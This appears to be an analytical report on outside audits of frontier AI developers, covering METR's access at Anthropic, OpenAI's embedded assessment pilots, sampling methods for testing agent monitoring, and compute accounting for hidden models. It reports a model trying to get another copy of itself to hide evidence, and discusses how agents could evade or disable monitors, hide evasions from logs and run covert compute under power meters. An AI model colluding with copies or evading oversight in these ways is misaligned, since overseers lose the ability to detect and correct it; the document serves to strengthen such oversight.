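An assessor with a staff login can also open logs without asking, and can follow or drop a hunch without anyone's approval. If the assessor had to request the logs, the company would learn what they suspected, have time to prepare an answer, and perhaps decide how much to hand over.

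Evaluators with about as much access as Anthropic's own risk teams can still miss things, as those teams have. Anthropic overlooked one intrusion by its models for months because its search did not include a set of transcripts. METR's staff could have made the same mistake with the same tools, though a second group is likely to look in different places.

The team's size also limits what it can establish. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier lab. He points out that large banks get teams of resident examiners and decades of examined process, and expects METR's team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with Anthropic's documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security calls the arrangement the best news he had seen all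 week. Both views can be right, because six people can establish a great deal about the areas they choose to examine but very little about the rest.

### How METR measured the acceleration of Anthropic's research

METR was already working inside Anthropic under an older agreement. From 12 August to 29 October 2026 it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's AI research, and on 5 November it published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The speed-up matters because extreme abilities could arrive suddenly if models help to build better models. Outsiders could not have measured it from public information, because the most capable models involved were internal ones that they could not test.

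According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a blog's summary of the report, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff did the work. They interviewed about 15 people and received benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal surveys of how much AI helped each team, and figures on training compute, headcount, code written and spending on AI agents.

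Anthropic still set some limits, according to METR's account, which Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The interviews had a wide but predefined scope that left out particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases the company withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive. METR worked most closely with two researchers whom it believes to be Anthropic's best informed on measuring this acceleration. That must have saved weeks, but it also means that two Anthropic employees did some of the analysis and gave feedback on the rest.

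The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that Anthropic's models gained points 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it previously would have in two.

This is stronger evidence that progress sped up than that it doubled. Bot Mutiny reports that the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices of analysis, and that it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, which would probably make 1.9 too high, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

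The internal models made a big difference to the result. Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic's published document on another model, Haiku 5.5, had put the acceleration at 1.7, and METR attributes its higher figure to the unreleased models in its data. Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, a sceptic could still argue that the pace had changed only once, with a jump at Claude Mythos.

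METR's overall judgement is less precise than the statistical interval. Most of its staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. AECI is skewed towards tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. As Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains, the earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive.

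### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes were probably important in late 2025. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its old pace, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and without AI's contribution the pace would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

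The 80% is the least well-supported number in the assessment. METR could not compare Anthropic's progress with a year in which the company worked without AI, so it relied on interviews and informal polls on the company's Slack. Staff said in interviews that AI mostly assisted researchers and rarely did research alone. In October, users of the strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI.

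Infobae reports that METR treated those polls as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee doesn't make a company equally faster. If AI speeds up the steps that take half of a project's time by a factor of 12 but leaves the rest unchanged, such as waiting for a training run to finish, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times faster. So people can honestly make both a claim of 12 and an estimate of 2, and the polls can't settle whether the company-wide figure is 1.5 or 3.

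METR also looked for bottlenecks that might slow things down over the next 12 months, such as shortages of data or computing power, and saw no evidence of significant ones. It isn't confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during its eleven weeks of access as Anthropic supplied more detail. Longer access might have changed that understanding again.

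### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the public version, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

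The missing material includes the analysis of particular bottlenecks and the detailed description of the data METR had seen, which the public version only summarizes. The redactions also limited how METR could present more detailed estimates of the acceleration in AI development, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, published by KSL. METR concedes that the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

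Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious, since a report meant to warn of acceleration would defeat its purpose if it helped others accelerate. But it doesn't explain why a second independent reviewer couldn't read the full version in confidence. McCandlish also said this work was separate from the embedded evaluators Anthropic had pledged, so its redaction terms don't show how the October arrangement will operate.

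### What Anthropic had said before

Anthropic said in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. According to KSL, METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

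Anthropic's and METR's factors measure slightly different things. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) describes Anthropic's factor as comparing the pace of its research with the pace without AI. METR compared the pace in October with the pace in an earlier period, whatever the cause of the change. On METR's central figures, AI raised the pace from about 1.2 to 2, a factor of roughly 1.7. The earlier period already included some help from AI, so the factor compared with no AI would be higher. Anthropic's public sentence may have been literally true in August and still have left readers less concerned than they should have been.

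Earlier document reviews had reached a milder conclusion. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report and agreed that the risk from automated research was very low. In November, it thought the company's models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold.

Better access may not explain this change, because the dates also differ. The February report dealt with Opus 4.6, and Anthropic trained several stronger models between then and October, so a reviewer with the same thin evidence might also have been more worried by autumn. The February report also drew on non-public evidence, including internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

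The August report is a fairer test of what access adds, because its public and private versions described the same company in the same month. Readers of the private version learned that Anthropic thought a factor above two was plausible, while the public learned only that the factor had not reached two.

### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments, with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour; Transluce, a non-profit that studies how AI models behave; and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, depending on need, including model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with engineers. Each organisation has its own terms.

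Apollo will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions. They can see relevant code and datasets, query intermediate checkpoints, and read the results of training runs, along with the available reasoning and rewards, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. This access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible or for reasons of security or intellectual property, but it has agreed not to conceal information merely because it is unfavourable.

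Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to judge how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms more fully than any of the other announcements. Transluce staff will have access to a handful of models with their raw reasoning, including at least one internal-only model, as well as selected tests and many past transcripts. They can ask for more access, which OpenAI can grant or decline, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined.

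Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about internal-only models, so its public report can cover only released models, which outsiders could already test to some extent. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has some authority over the company.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors missed. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs.) METR can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run and decide for itself what to investigate. The agreement on a second assessment, of the monitors, was only preliminary. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make the models safer, so its pilot is closer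 to technical support than to an audit.

| Engagement | People and time | Access | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR with four developers | One-month window, February to March | Most capable internal models; company answers on use and monitoring | Report that no company could block; companies could redact details or leave silently |
| Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI | Three people, six days on site | Records of the agents' behaviour | Report on 26 August |
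| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring | Two people, three weeks | Code, documentation and some technical staff, with an escort | Broad summary; assessors couldn't disclose redactions |
| METR on research acceleration at Anthropic | About 2.5 full-time staff, 11 weeks | Internal metrics and about 15 interviews on agreed topics | Conclusions, without most of the most informative evidence |
| METR's staff access at Anthropic | Six people, from October | Comparable to Anthropic's own risk teams | Reports without prior approval; limited categories of redaction |
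| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Agreed models, periods and claims; staff whom OpenAI selects | Two reports; OpenAI can request redaction of confidential evidence |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models; selected tests and transcripts | Report on released models only, with possible redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | One training run first | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Reports planned |
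| Goodfire at OpenAI | Embedded interpretability researchers | Models' internals during training | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

None of the four pilots appears to have reported by 28 November, when Mowshowitz reviewed their terms. Transluce had not yet started. Apollo's four months would not end until mid-March 2027, even if its team had started on the day of the announcement.

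### Could Apollo confirm that no model attempted subversion?

Apollo will assess four claims: that OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive for subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models "have not attempted subversion during internal use", and that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. The claim about internal use is the hardest to confirm because the evidence must cover all internal use.

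Apollo first needs to define subversion. Most people would count GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to get another copy of itself to hide evidence as subversion, so the claim may already be false for that model. It could still be true if Apollo and OpenAI define subversion narrowly or apply the claim only to other models and later months. Readers of Apollo's report should check the definition and scope before reading the verdict.

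Within the boundaries, Apollo would need a log of every session, including the model's reasoning and each action it took, and a separate count of sessions to show that none is missing. OpenAI's list for the first stage includes its monitoring systems and the behaviours they flagged. Those behaviours are a good place to look for attempts, but the monitors might miss clever ones. To estimate how many they missed, Apollo would have to search a random sample of unflagged sessions.

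METR had estimated that only 75% to 94% of traffic from OpenAI's strongest internal agents was eligible for monitoring. If the monitor recognises 80% of the attempts it sees, and attempts are equally common in monitored and unmonitored traffic, a single attempt would have a 60% to 75% chance of being detected. Finding no attempts would make it less likely that one had occurred, but there would still be a fair chance that one had gone undetected.

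The 80% in that calculation is invented, and the true rate depends on Apollo's fourth claim, about detectability. If models can plan subversion without writing anything recognisable, even a complete log will show no sign of it. Apollo could measure detection by planting realistic attempts and counting how many the monitor catches, but the result would cover only the kinds of attempt its researchers can imagine.

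Logs also don't record their own gaps, so Apollo would have to learn about those from employees. Under the pilot's terms, Apollo can talk to authorised employees OpenAI has selected, though it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report. Follow-up questions about confidential information also go through OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

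Suppose an authorised engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week in May. Apollo can't publish this based on the conversation alone. It must either confirm the outage independently, for example from the logs, or get a company attestation, a formal statement from OpenAI that the outage happened. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

The attestation rule keeps one employee's mistake or grudge out of a public report, and a company that signs a false statement takes a real legal risk. But the rule works badly for facts that left no record, which are the ones an auditor most needs from staff. For example, OpenAI could decline to attest to the outage, and the public would learn only that Apollo had asked about something.

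If all goes well, Apollo could honestly report at most that it found no attempt at subversion in the models, months and records it examined, and that its methods would have caught a stated share of planted attempts. That result would be useful, but it would not confirm OpenAI's claim as worded, which has no such limits.

### Employee-like access

The pilots don't provide the "employee-like access" that Altman promised, as Transluce acknowledges in its announcement. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seem really able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR proposed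 in October.

The missing Slack access is probably the most useful item on Von Arx's list. Employees complain to each other about broken monitors long before anyone writes a report, and an assessor who can search those messages doesn't need an introduction to the right person. Slack access would also expose much private and commercial information unrelated to safety.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, Boise State Public Radio reports. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Developers also worry that evaluators could carry secrets to a rival, according to CNA, which is a fair reason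 for escorts and company devices.

Confidentiality is a weaker reason for OpenAI to choose whom assessors interview. An approved list does not protect secrets from an assessor who has already signed a confidentiality agreement and can read the source code, and it gives OpenAI a say in which problems the assessor hears about. Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome OpenAI's voluntary pilots but also say plainly that they fall short of Altman's promise. Anthropic's arrangement with METR suggests that broader access is practical, at least for six people. OpenAI could easily close part of the gap by letting assessors choose their own interviewees and talk to them without a company representative. This is particularly relevant after OpenAI dismissed three researchers in October.

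## Sampling records to see whether internal controls work

Even evaluators with full access to a company's logs can't read every session of every agent. Accountants have long had the same problem with invoices, so they test a company's internal controls on a sample of records. Their methods apply fairly well to internal model use if the auditor has a complete list of records to sample from and the systems under audit don't adapt to the audit.

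### Walkthrough, design and operation

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the firms that audit American listed companies. Under *AS 2201*, its standard for auditing controls over financial reporting, an auditor often starts with a walkthrough. The auditor follows one transaction from its origin to the company's financial records, using the same documents and software as the staff, and questions employees at each important step.

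A walkthrough of internal model use could follow one engineer's request to use an unreleased model. The auditor would find out who approved the request, which system granted the permission, what was logged from the engineer's first agent session, whether the monitor scanned that session, and who would have received an alert. This can reveal a missing step before the auditor draws a sample.

The auditor then reviews the control's design by asking whether it would achieve its purpose if competent people with the right authority ran it exactly as written. A monitor that scans an agent's messages but not the commands the agent runs would fail this review even if the monitor never crashed.

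A well-designed control can still fail in practice, so the auditor also tests operating effectiveness. The PCAOB ranks four kinds of evidence for this, from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting records, and performing the control again. An auditor could repeat a monitoring control by running a session that contains a forbidden command and checking whether an alert appears, or by independently deciding which of last month's alerts staff should have escalated.

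Asking staff is not enough to show that a control works. This limits much of the existing evidence on internal use, including what METR learned about monitoring in its pilot with four developers.

The PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective without working every time. That makes sense for most accounts, where one missed approval usually affects one payment, but less sense for a model that could copy its own weights to an outside server, because a single lapse might allow it to do so.

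### Reports on a date and reports on a period

Software companies already pay for audits of this kind. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, related matters such as confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked throughout a period, often six or twelve months, and describes the accountant's tests and their results.

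Frontier developers have security certifications of this sort. But in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) find little evidence that outside assurance extends to company-wide controls or compliance with safety frameworks. They add that it mostly doesn't cover the risks of using models internally before release. The company decides which system a SOC 2 report covers, so a clean Type 2 report on a customer product may contain no evidence about the machines where researchers run unreleased models.

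An auditor could apply the same distinction to the main controls on internal use.

| Control | Evidence about one date (as in Type 1) | Evidence about a period (as in Type 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Access approval | The approval rule, current permission settings, and one request followed from start to finish | A random sample of people who had access at any time in the period, each traced back to a dated approval |
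| Activity monitoring | The monitor's design and settings, and one session followed from agent to alert | A random sample of sessions from the whole period, records of outages and changed settings, and planted test sessions |
| Incident escalation | The written procedure, the list of people on call, and one real or simulated alert followed through | Every serious alert in the period, how long each took to reach someone able to stop the model, and unannounced drills |

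To test access approval, the auditor should sample people who had access and look for their approvals. Sampling the approvals instead would reveal badly justified ones, but not engineers who had access without approval.

If a company replaces a weak monitor, an auditor of internal model use should test the old monitor as well as the new one, and report on the months when the company relied on the old one. A better monitor installed in June doesn't undo what an agent did in March. The practice for financial controls would therefore be a poor fit. The audit opinion on a listed company's financial controls applies to a single date, even though the auditor gathers evidence over a longer period. If the company replaces a weak control before that date, and the new one has run long enough to test, the auditor doesn't have to test the old one for that opinion.

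Frequent changes also leave fewer sampled records for each version of a control. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a yearly report could cover four model generations. If the company changed its monitor for each one, a sample of 300 sessions would include only about 75 from each version.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a fraction p of agent sessions never reached the monitor. The chance that a randomly chosen session did reach it is 1 − p, and the chance that all n sessions in a random sample did is (1 − p)^n. The auditor wants to know how large p could be before a clean sample would be surprising. If "surprising" means a chance below 5%, the auditor sets (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solves for p:

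p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For large samples it is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The table shows the bound for a developer running 30,000 agents at once.

| Random sample with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Unmonitored agents this allows among 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 6.4% | About 1,930 |
| 60 | 4.9% | About 1,460 |
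| 300 | 1.0% | About 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 30 |

So an auditor could check 300 agents, find that all of them were monitored, and still be unable to rule out 300 others that were unmonitored. The bound is the highest number that reasonably fits the evidence, and the true number could well be zero.

The smaller samples in the table are normal in accounting. In its manual for federal audits, the US Congress's audit office sets a minimum of 45 items for testing a control (GAO, 2026). The PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, gives the example of an auditor who can tolerate a 5% failure rate and finds no failures in 60 items. The auditor may conclude that the risk of a true rate above 5% is acceptably low. If two of the 60 items fail, the auditor may conclude that the risk is unacceptably high, and the same mathematics gives an upper bound on the true rate of about 10%.

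The bound barely depends on the size of the population, as long as it is much larger than the sample. Three hundred clean sessions put an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate whether the log contains 30,000 sessions or 3 million. But 1% is 300 sessions in the smaller log and 30,000 in the larger one, so the same percentage can be tolerable at one company and alarming at another.

Sampling is a poor way to check a claim that every agent is monitored. To have a 95% chance of including a single unmonitored agent among 30,000, the auditor would have to check 28,500 of them. If ten were unmonitored, the auditor would still have to check about 7,800. It makes more sense for software to compare the full list of running agents with the list of monitored ones, and for the auditor to test whether that comparison works.

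Incident escalation has the opposite problem, because there may be too few cases to sample. If a company had four serious alerts in six months and handled all of them perfectly, the upper bound on its failure rate would still be 53%. Unannounced drills are the obvious way to get more cases.

The PCAOB tells auditors that if they can't check a sampled item and no alternative test is available, they should ordinarily count it as a failure. An auditor of AI systems should be at least as strict, since a log may be missing because a disk was full or because an agent deleted it. The PCAOB also treats controls that work only in combination as a single procedure, so if the monitor raised an alert and nobody read it, the auditor should count that session as a failure too.

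### When the bound fails

The bound applies only to the list the auditor sampled from, so even a very large sample can't make up for agents missing from that list.

Accountants get around this by starting from a different record. According to GAO's manual, an auditor checks whether recorded sales are real by picking entries from the ledger and looking for the documents behind them. To check whether any sales are missing, the auditor starts with an independent source, such as the shipping log, and traces those items to the ledger. For internal agents, the auditor could take a sample of jobs from the records of the software that assigns jobs to machines and check that each one appears in the monitoring log. This works only if those records are complete, which the auditor can partly check against the company's total computing power.

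A bound on the failure rate also doesn't show whether failures are clustered. If a monitor is down for a weekend, it misses about 0.5% of the year's sessions, assuming steady use. A random sample of 300 sessions from the whole year would miss the outage about 19% of the time. The 1% bound would still hold, but readers might imagine a few scattered lapses when in fact no agents were monitored for two days.

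The bound itself becomes wrong if the auditor also samples in clusters. Suppose the auditor picks ten days at random and checks 30 sessions on each. If outages last whole days, the 30 sessions from one day will all pass or all fail, so the auditor effectively has ten observations rather than 300. The upper bound is then 26%, which means the monitor could have been down for about a quarter of the year.

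Adaptive systems are the hardest case because, unlike an invoice, they might respond to the possibility of an audit. An agent might evade the monitor and leave a record that looks normal. Suppose agents hide nine out of ten evasions. A clean sample of 300 sessions would suggest that visible evasions occur in no more than about 1% of sessions, but the total rate could be as high as 10%. If agents hide every evasion, a sample of any size will come back clean. The PCAOB calls this kind of problem nonsampling risk, meaning that an auditor could examine every item and still miss what is wrong.

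One deliberate evasion in the sample would also matter more than one crash. The PCAOB notes that an irregularity ordinarily calls for a broader look at its implications than an error does. Thousands of agents may share the same weights, so if one disables its monitor, the others might do the same in similar circumstances. An auditor who reported this as "one failure in 300" would badly understate the problem.

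It helps if the auditor keeps the selection secret until the period is over, takes logs from machines that the agents can't write to, and varies the tests from year to year, as PCAOB's standard on financial controls already requires. The auditor could also plant realistic evasions to get a rough idea of how many show up in the records. But the 1% figure is reliable only for failures that don't depend on whether anyone is likely to check, such as crashes and forgotten settings.

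### How often mature audits fall short

Financial audits fall short fairly often, even though they have detailed standards, qualified staff and a regulator that inspects them. The PCAOB reviews a selection of audits each year and counts those in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence.

On 13 August 2026 the PCAOB published the results of its 2025 inspections of the six largest firms. It found such deficiencies in 8% of the audits it reviewed at the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2023, according to *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026). Deloitte and EY had the lowest rates, at 5%, while KPMG's was 13%. The rates at the other two firms were 34% for BDO and 33% for Grant Thornton.

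The rates were also higher outside the largest firms. The PCAOB found problems in 39% of all the audits it inspected in 2024, and in about half of the inspected audits by eight mid-sized firms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025). Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that it found problems in 66% of the brokerage-firm audits it inspected in 2025.

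A deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the company's accounts were wrong. As PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) explains, inspectors often can't tell whether they were, because they see only the auditor's files and the company's public disclosures. In one of Deloitte's three deficient audits, the firm tested no controls over the accuracy of the prices that some of the client's business units used to record revenue, and for one unit it also tested too small a sample of revenue. An auditor of AI developers could easily make both mistakes.

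These rates don't describe the average audit either, since the PCAOB mostly picks audits it considers risky. Of the 64 Deloitte audits it reviewed, it chose only 12 at random. None of those 12 was deficient, but a sample that small is still compatible with a deficiency rate of up to 22%.

The improvement at the Big Four may not be entirely real. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026) estimates a 1 in 14,000 probability that the fall from 20% to 8% was due to chance, and suggests that the regulator may have become more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Firms can also challenge draft findings in private. The post acknowledges that this explanation is speculative, and EY attributes its own improvement to a $1 billion investment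 in technology and staff.

Outsiders can't answer the question, because US law keeps the inspection process confidential. The PCAOB also warns that its results aren't necessarily comparable from year to year. Still, its inspections give readers of financial audits some idea of how often auditors sign off without enough evidence, while readers of AI audits have no similar figures.

### What internal audit adds

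Internal auditors test the controls that other teams run, and they report directly to the board. They are usually employees, though a company can hire an outside firm for some or all of the work. Gomez and colleagues divide what internal auditors could examine at a frontier developer into models, the systems around them, and governance. They expect findings about models to go out of date fastest, because models and the methods of attacking them change often. Tests of access controls, logging and monitoring stay valid for longer, and ordinary IT auditors already have most of the necessary skills.

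An internal team's main advantage is that it is there all year. If engineers change a monitor in March, the team can test the new version that month and check in April that they have fixed any faults. It can also learn where staff run forgotten scripts, which an outsider with a few weeks on site might never discover. And because the team works inside the company, the company has to share fewer secrets with outsiders.

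The EU's Code of Practice gives companies a reason to set up such a team. Gomez and colleagues explain that signatories must assign responsibility for assessing how well they manage systemic risk, and report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The Code lets each company choose who does the assessment.

Even an excellent internal team can't replace outside review, because the company pays its members, can dismiss them and decides whether anyone outside sees their findings. A board that wants to release a model quickly may also be reluctant to hear bad news about it. Gomez and colleagues suggest combining an internal head of audit with outside specialists. This brings in expertise and some independence, but the company still sees the results first.

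Outside review can help even a well-staffed developer. METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, though CNA reports that they had not verified the fixes.

A good internal audit team also reduces the work of outside review. An outside auditor can repeat a random sample of the team's tests. If 60 repeated tests all reproduce the original results, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the team's other results would change if those tests were repeated. The auditor can then spend the remaining time on systems the team never tested.

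## Computing records and undeclared models

Sampling a company's records can't reveal a model the company never recorded. Compute accounting, which compares a company's total computing power with the work it has declared, might reveal one, because every model needs chips to run. A frontier developer's chips are expensive, bulky and fairly easy to count.

### The steps of compute accounting

The auditor starts with purchase records and cloud contracts, which give a first count of the AI chips the company owns or rents. The auditor can then visit some of the server halls and compare the chips' serial numbers with those records.

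The next step is to estimate capacity by multiplying the number of chips, their advertised peak speed, their utilisation and the length of the period. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach. It is rarely 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other.

The auditor then collects workload logs, mainly from the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines. The logs should show each job's start and end times, how many chips it used and who started it. The auditor matches each job to a declared model. A training job should have produced a checkpoint on the company's list. An inference job, which runs a trained model to get answers, should have loaded weights whose hash is on the list.

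The auditor will usually be unable to match some of the computing time to a declared model. Much of it will usually have an innocent explanation, such as crashed runs, abandoned experiments or idle machines. It makes sense for the auditor to start with the largest unmatched items, ask for the code and checkpoints, and speak with the engineer who started the job.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes using the same arithmetic to prove that a company has not trained a model above some size. The company would verify all its workloads, show that none contributed to such a run, and show that together they add up to the full capacity of its data centres.

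### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and averages 40% utilisation. Together the chips perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the yearly total is about 1.3 × 10^27 operations.

Suppose the auditor matches 95% of this to declared models. The other 5% is about 6 × 10^25 operations, which is what 5,000 of the cluster's 100,000 chips would perform in a year at 40% utilisation. By outside estimates, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the company could have trained about three such models within the remainder.

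The company could also have used the remainder to run a model. Producing one token takes about two operations for each active parameter (each weight the model uses for that token). A model with 10^11 active parameters therefore needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, and the remainder would be enough to produce about 3 × 10^14 tokens. An agent that continuously writes 50 tokens a second produces about 1.6 billion tokens a year, so the remainder could run roughly 200,000 agents for a year. The real number would be lower, because agents also read a lot of text and chips generate text less efficiently than they train, but even a tenth of it would be 20,000 undeclared agents.

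| Undeclared work | Operations | Share of the example's yearly total |
|---|---|---|
| Training run at California's threshold | 10^26 | 8% |
| Training run the size of GPT-4's | 2 × 10^25 | 1.6% |
| Training run at the EU's threshold for systemic risk | 10^25 | 0.8% |
| 1,000 agents writing 50 tokens a second all year | 3 × 10^23 | 0.025% |
| Fine-tuning a model with 10^11 active parameters on a billion tokens | 6 × 10^20 | 0.00005% |

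Compute accounting is therefore a promising way to find large training runs, provided the auditor can shrink the remainder to about 1%. It is close to useless for finding fine-tuning. The fine-tuning job in the table would take the whole cluster 15 seconds, and the 5% remainder could hide about 100,000 such jobs. Undeclared internal use falls in between. An auditor might notice if a company secretly moved most of its staff to an unlisted model, but a thousand agents could do a lot of damage while using too little compute to notice.

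Getting the remainder down to 1% is hard because nobody knows utilisation that precisely. If the company reports 40% and its chips average 42%, the difference is 5% of the declared total, which is as large as the remainder in the example. Programs also often calculate the same intermediate result twice to save memory, so chips perform more operations than the size of the model implies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists estimating the best utilisation a given workload could achieve as an open research problem.

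An auditor can avoid part of this problem by counting chip-hours instead of operations. The example cluster has 876 million chip-hours a year, and the scheduler records who had which chips and for how long. But a job logged as a declared training run might have run something else. To rule that out, the auditor needs evidence about what the chips were doing, preferably from someone other than the developer.

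### Who else holds records

Several other organisations keep records that could confirm or contradict the developer's figures.

| Who holds the record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Chips rented, for how long, and by which customer | Which model ran on them |
| Chip maker or seller | How many chips the developer bought | Resales, rented chips, and purchases through other companies |
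| Electricity supplier | How much power a site drew | Whether AI chips used it, and for what |
| Network operator | How much data entered and left the site | Traffic between chips inside the building |

Cloud providers probably have the most useful records, because they bill by the hour and have a commercial reason to count correctly. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites proposals for providers to keep records and verify compliance with AI rules. A developer could split a run among several providers so that none of them notices its size, so the auditor needs records from all of them. With the developer's permission, the auditor could request these records directly from the providers, just as financial auditors write to a client's banks to confirm its balances.

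Electricity records are a weak sign of model training. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a site with computing power equal to 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts, which the utility can see but which resembles other large loads. A company can also generate its own power. Outside network traffic is an even weaker sign, because the heavy traffic in a training run passes between chips inside the building.

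### How much a power meter can rule out

An auditor could meter the power supply of a known data centre and compare the energy used with the energy the declared work should need. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much undeclared work a company could hide from such a meter.

Operations vary in how much energy they use, which makes it harder to check declared work against an energy total. On Nvidia's A100 chips, an operation in a common 16-bit number format used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the numbers being multiplied. An auditor who knows only the number of declared operations has to accept any total that averages within that range. A dishonest company could run its declared work on numbers that take less energy to multiply, saving up to 1.09 picojoules per operation, and use the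 saved energy for hidden work. The least energy-intensive hidden operations use about 0.51 picojoules, so each declared operation could free enough energy for about two hidden ones.

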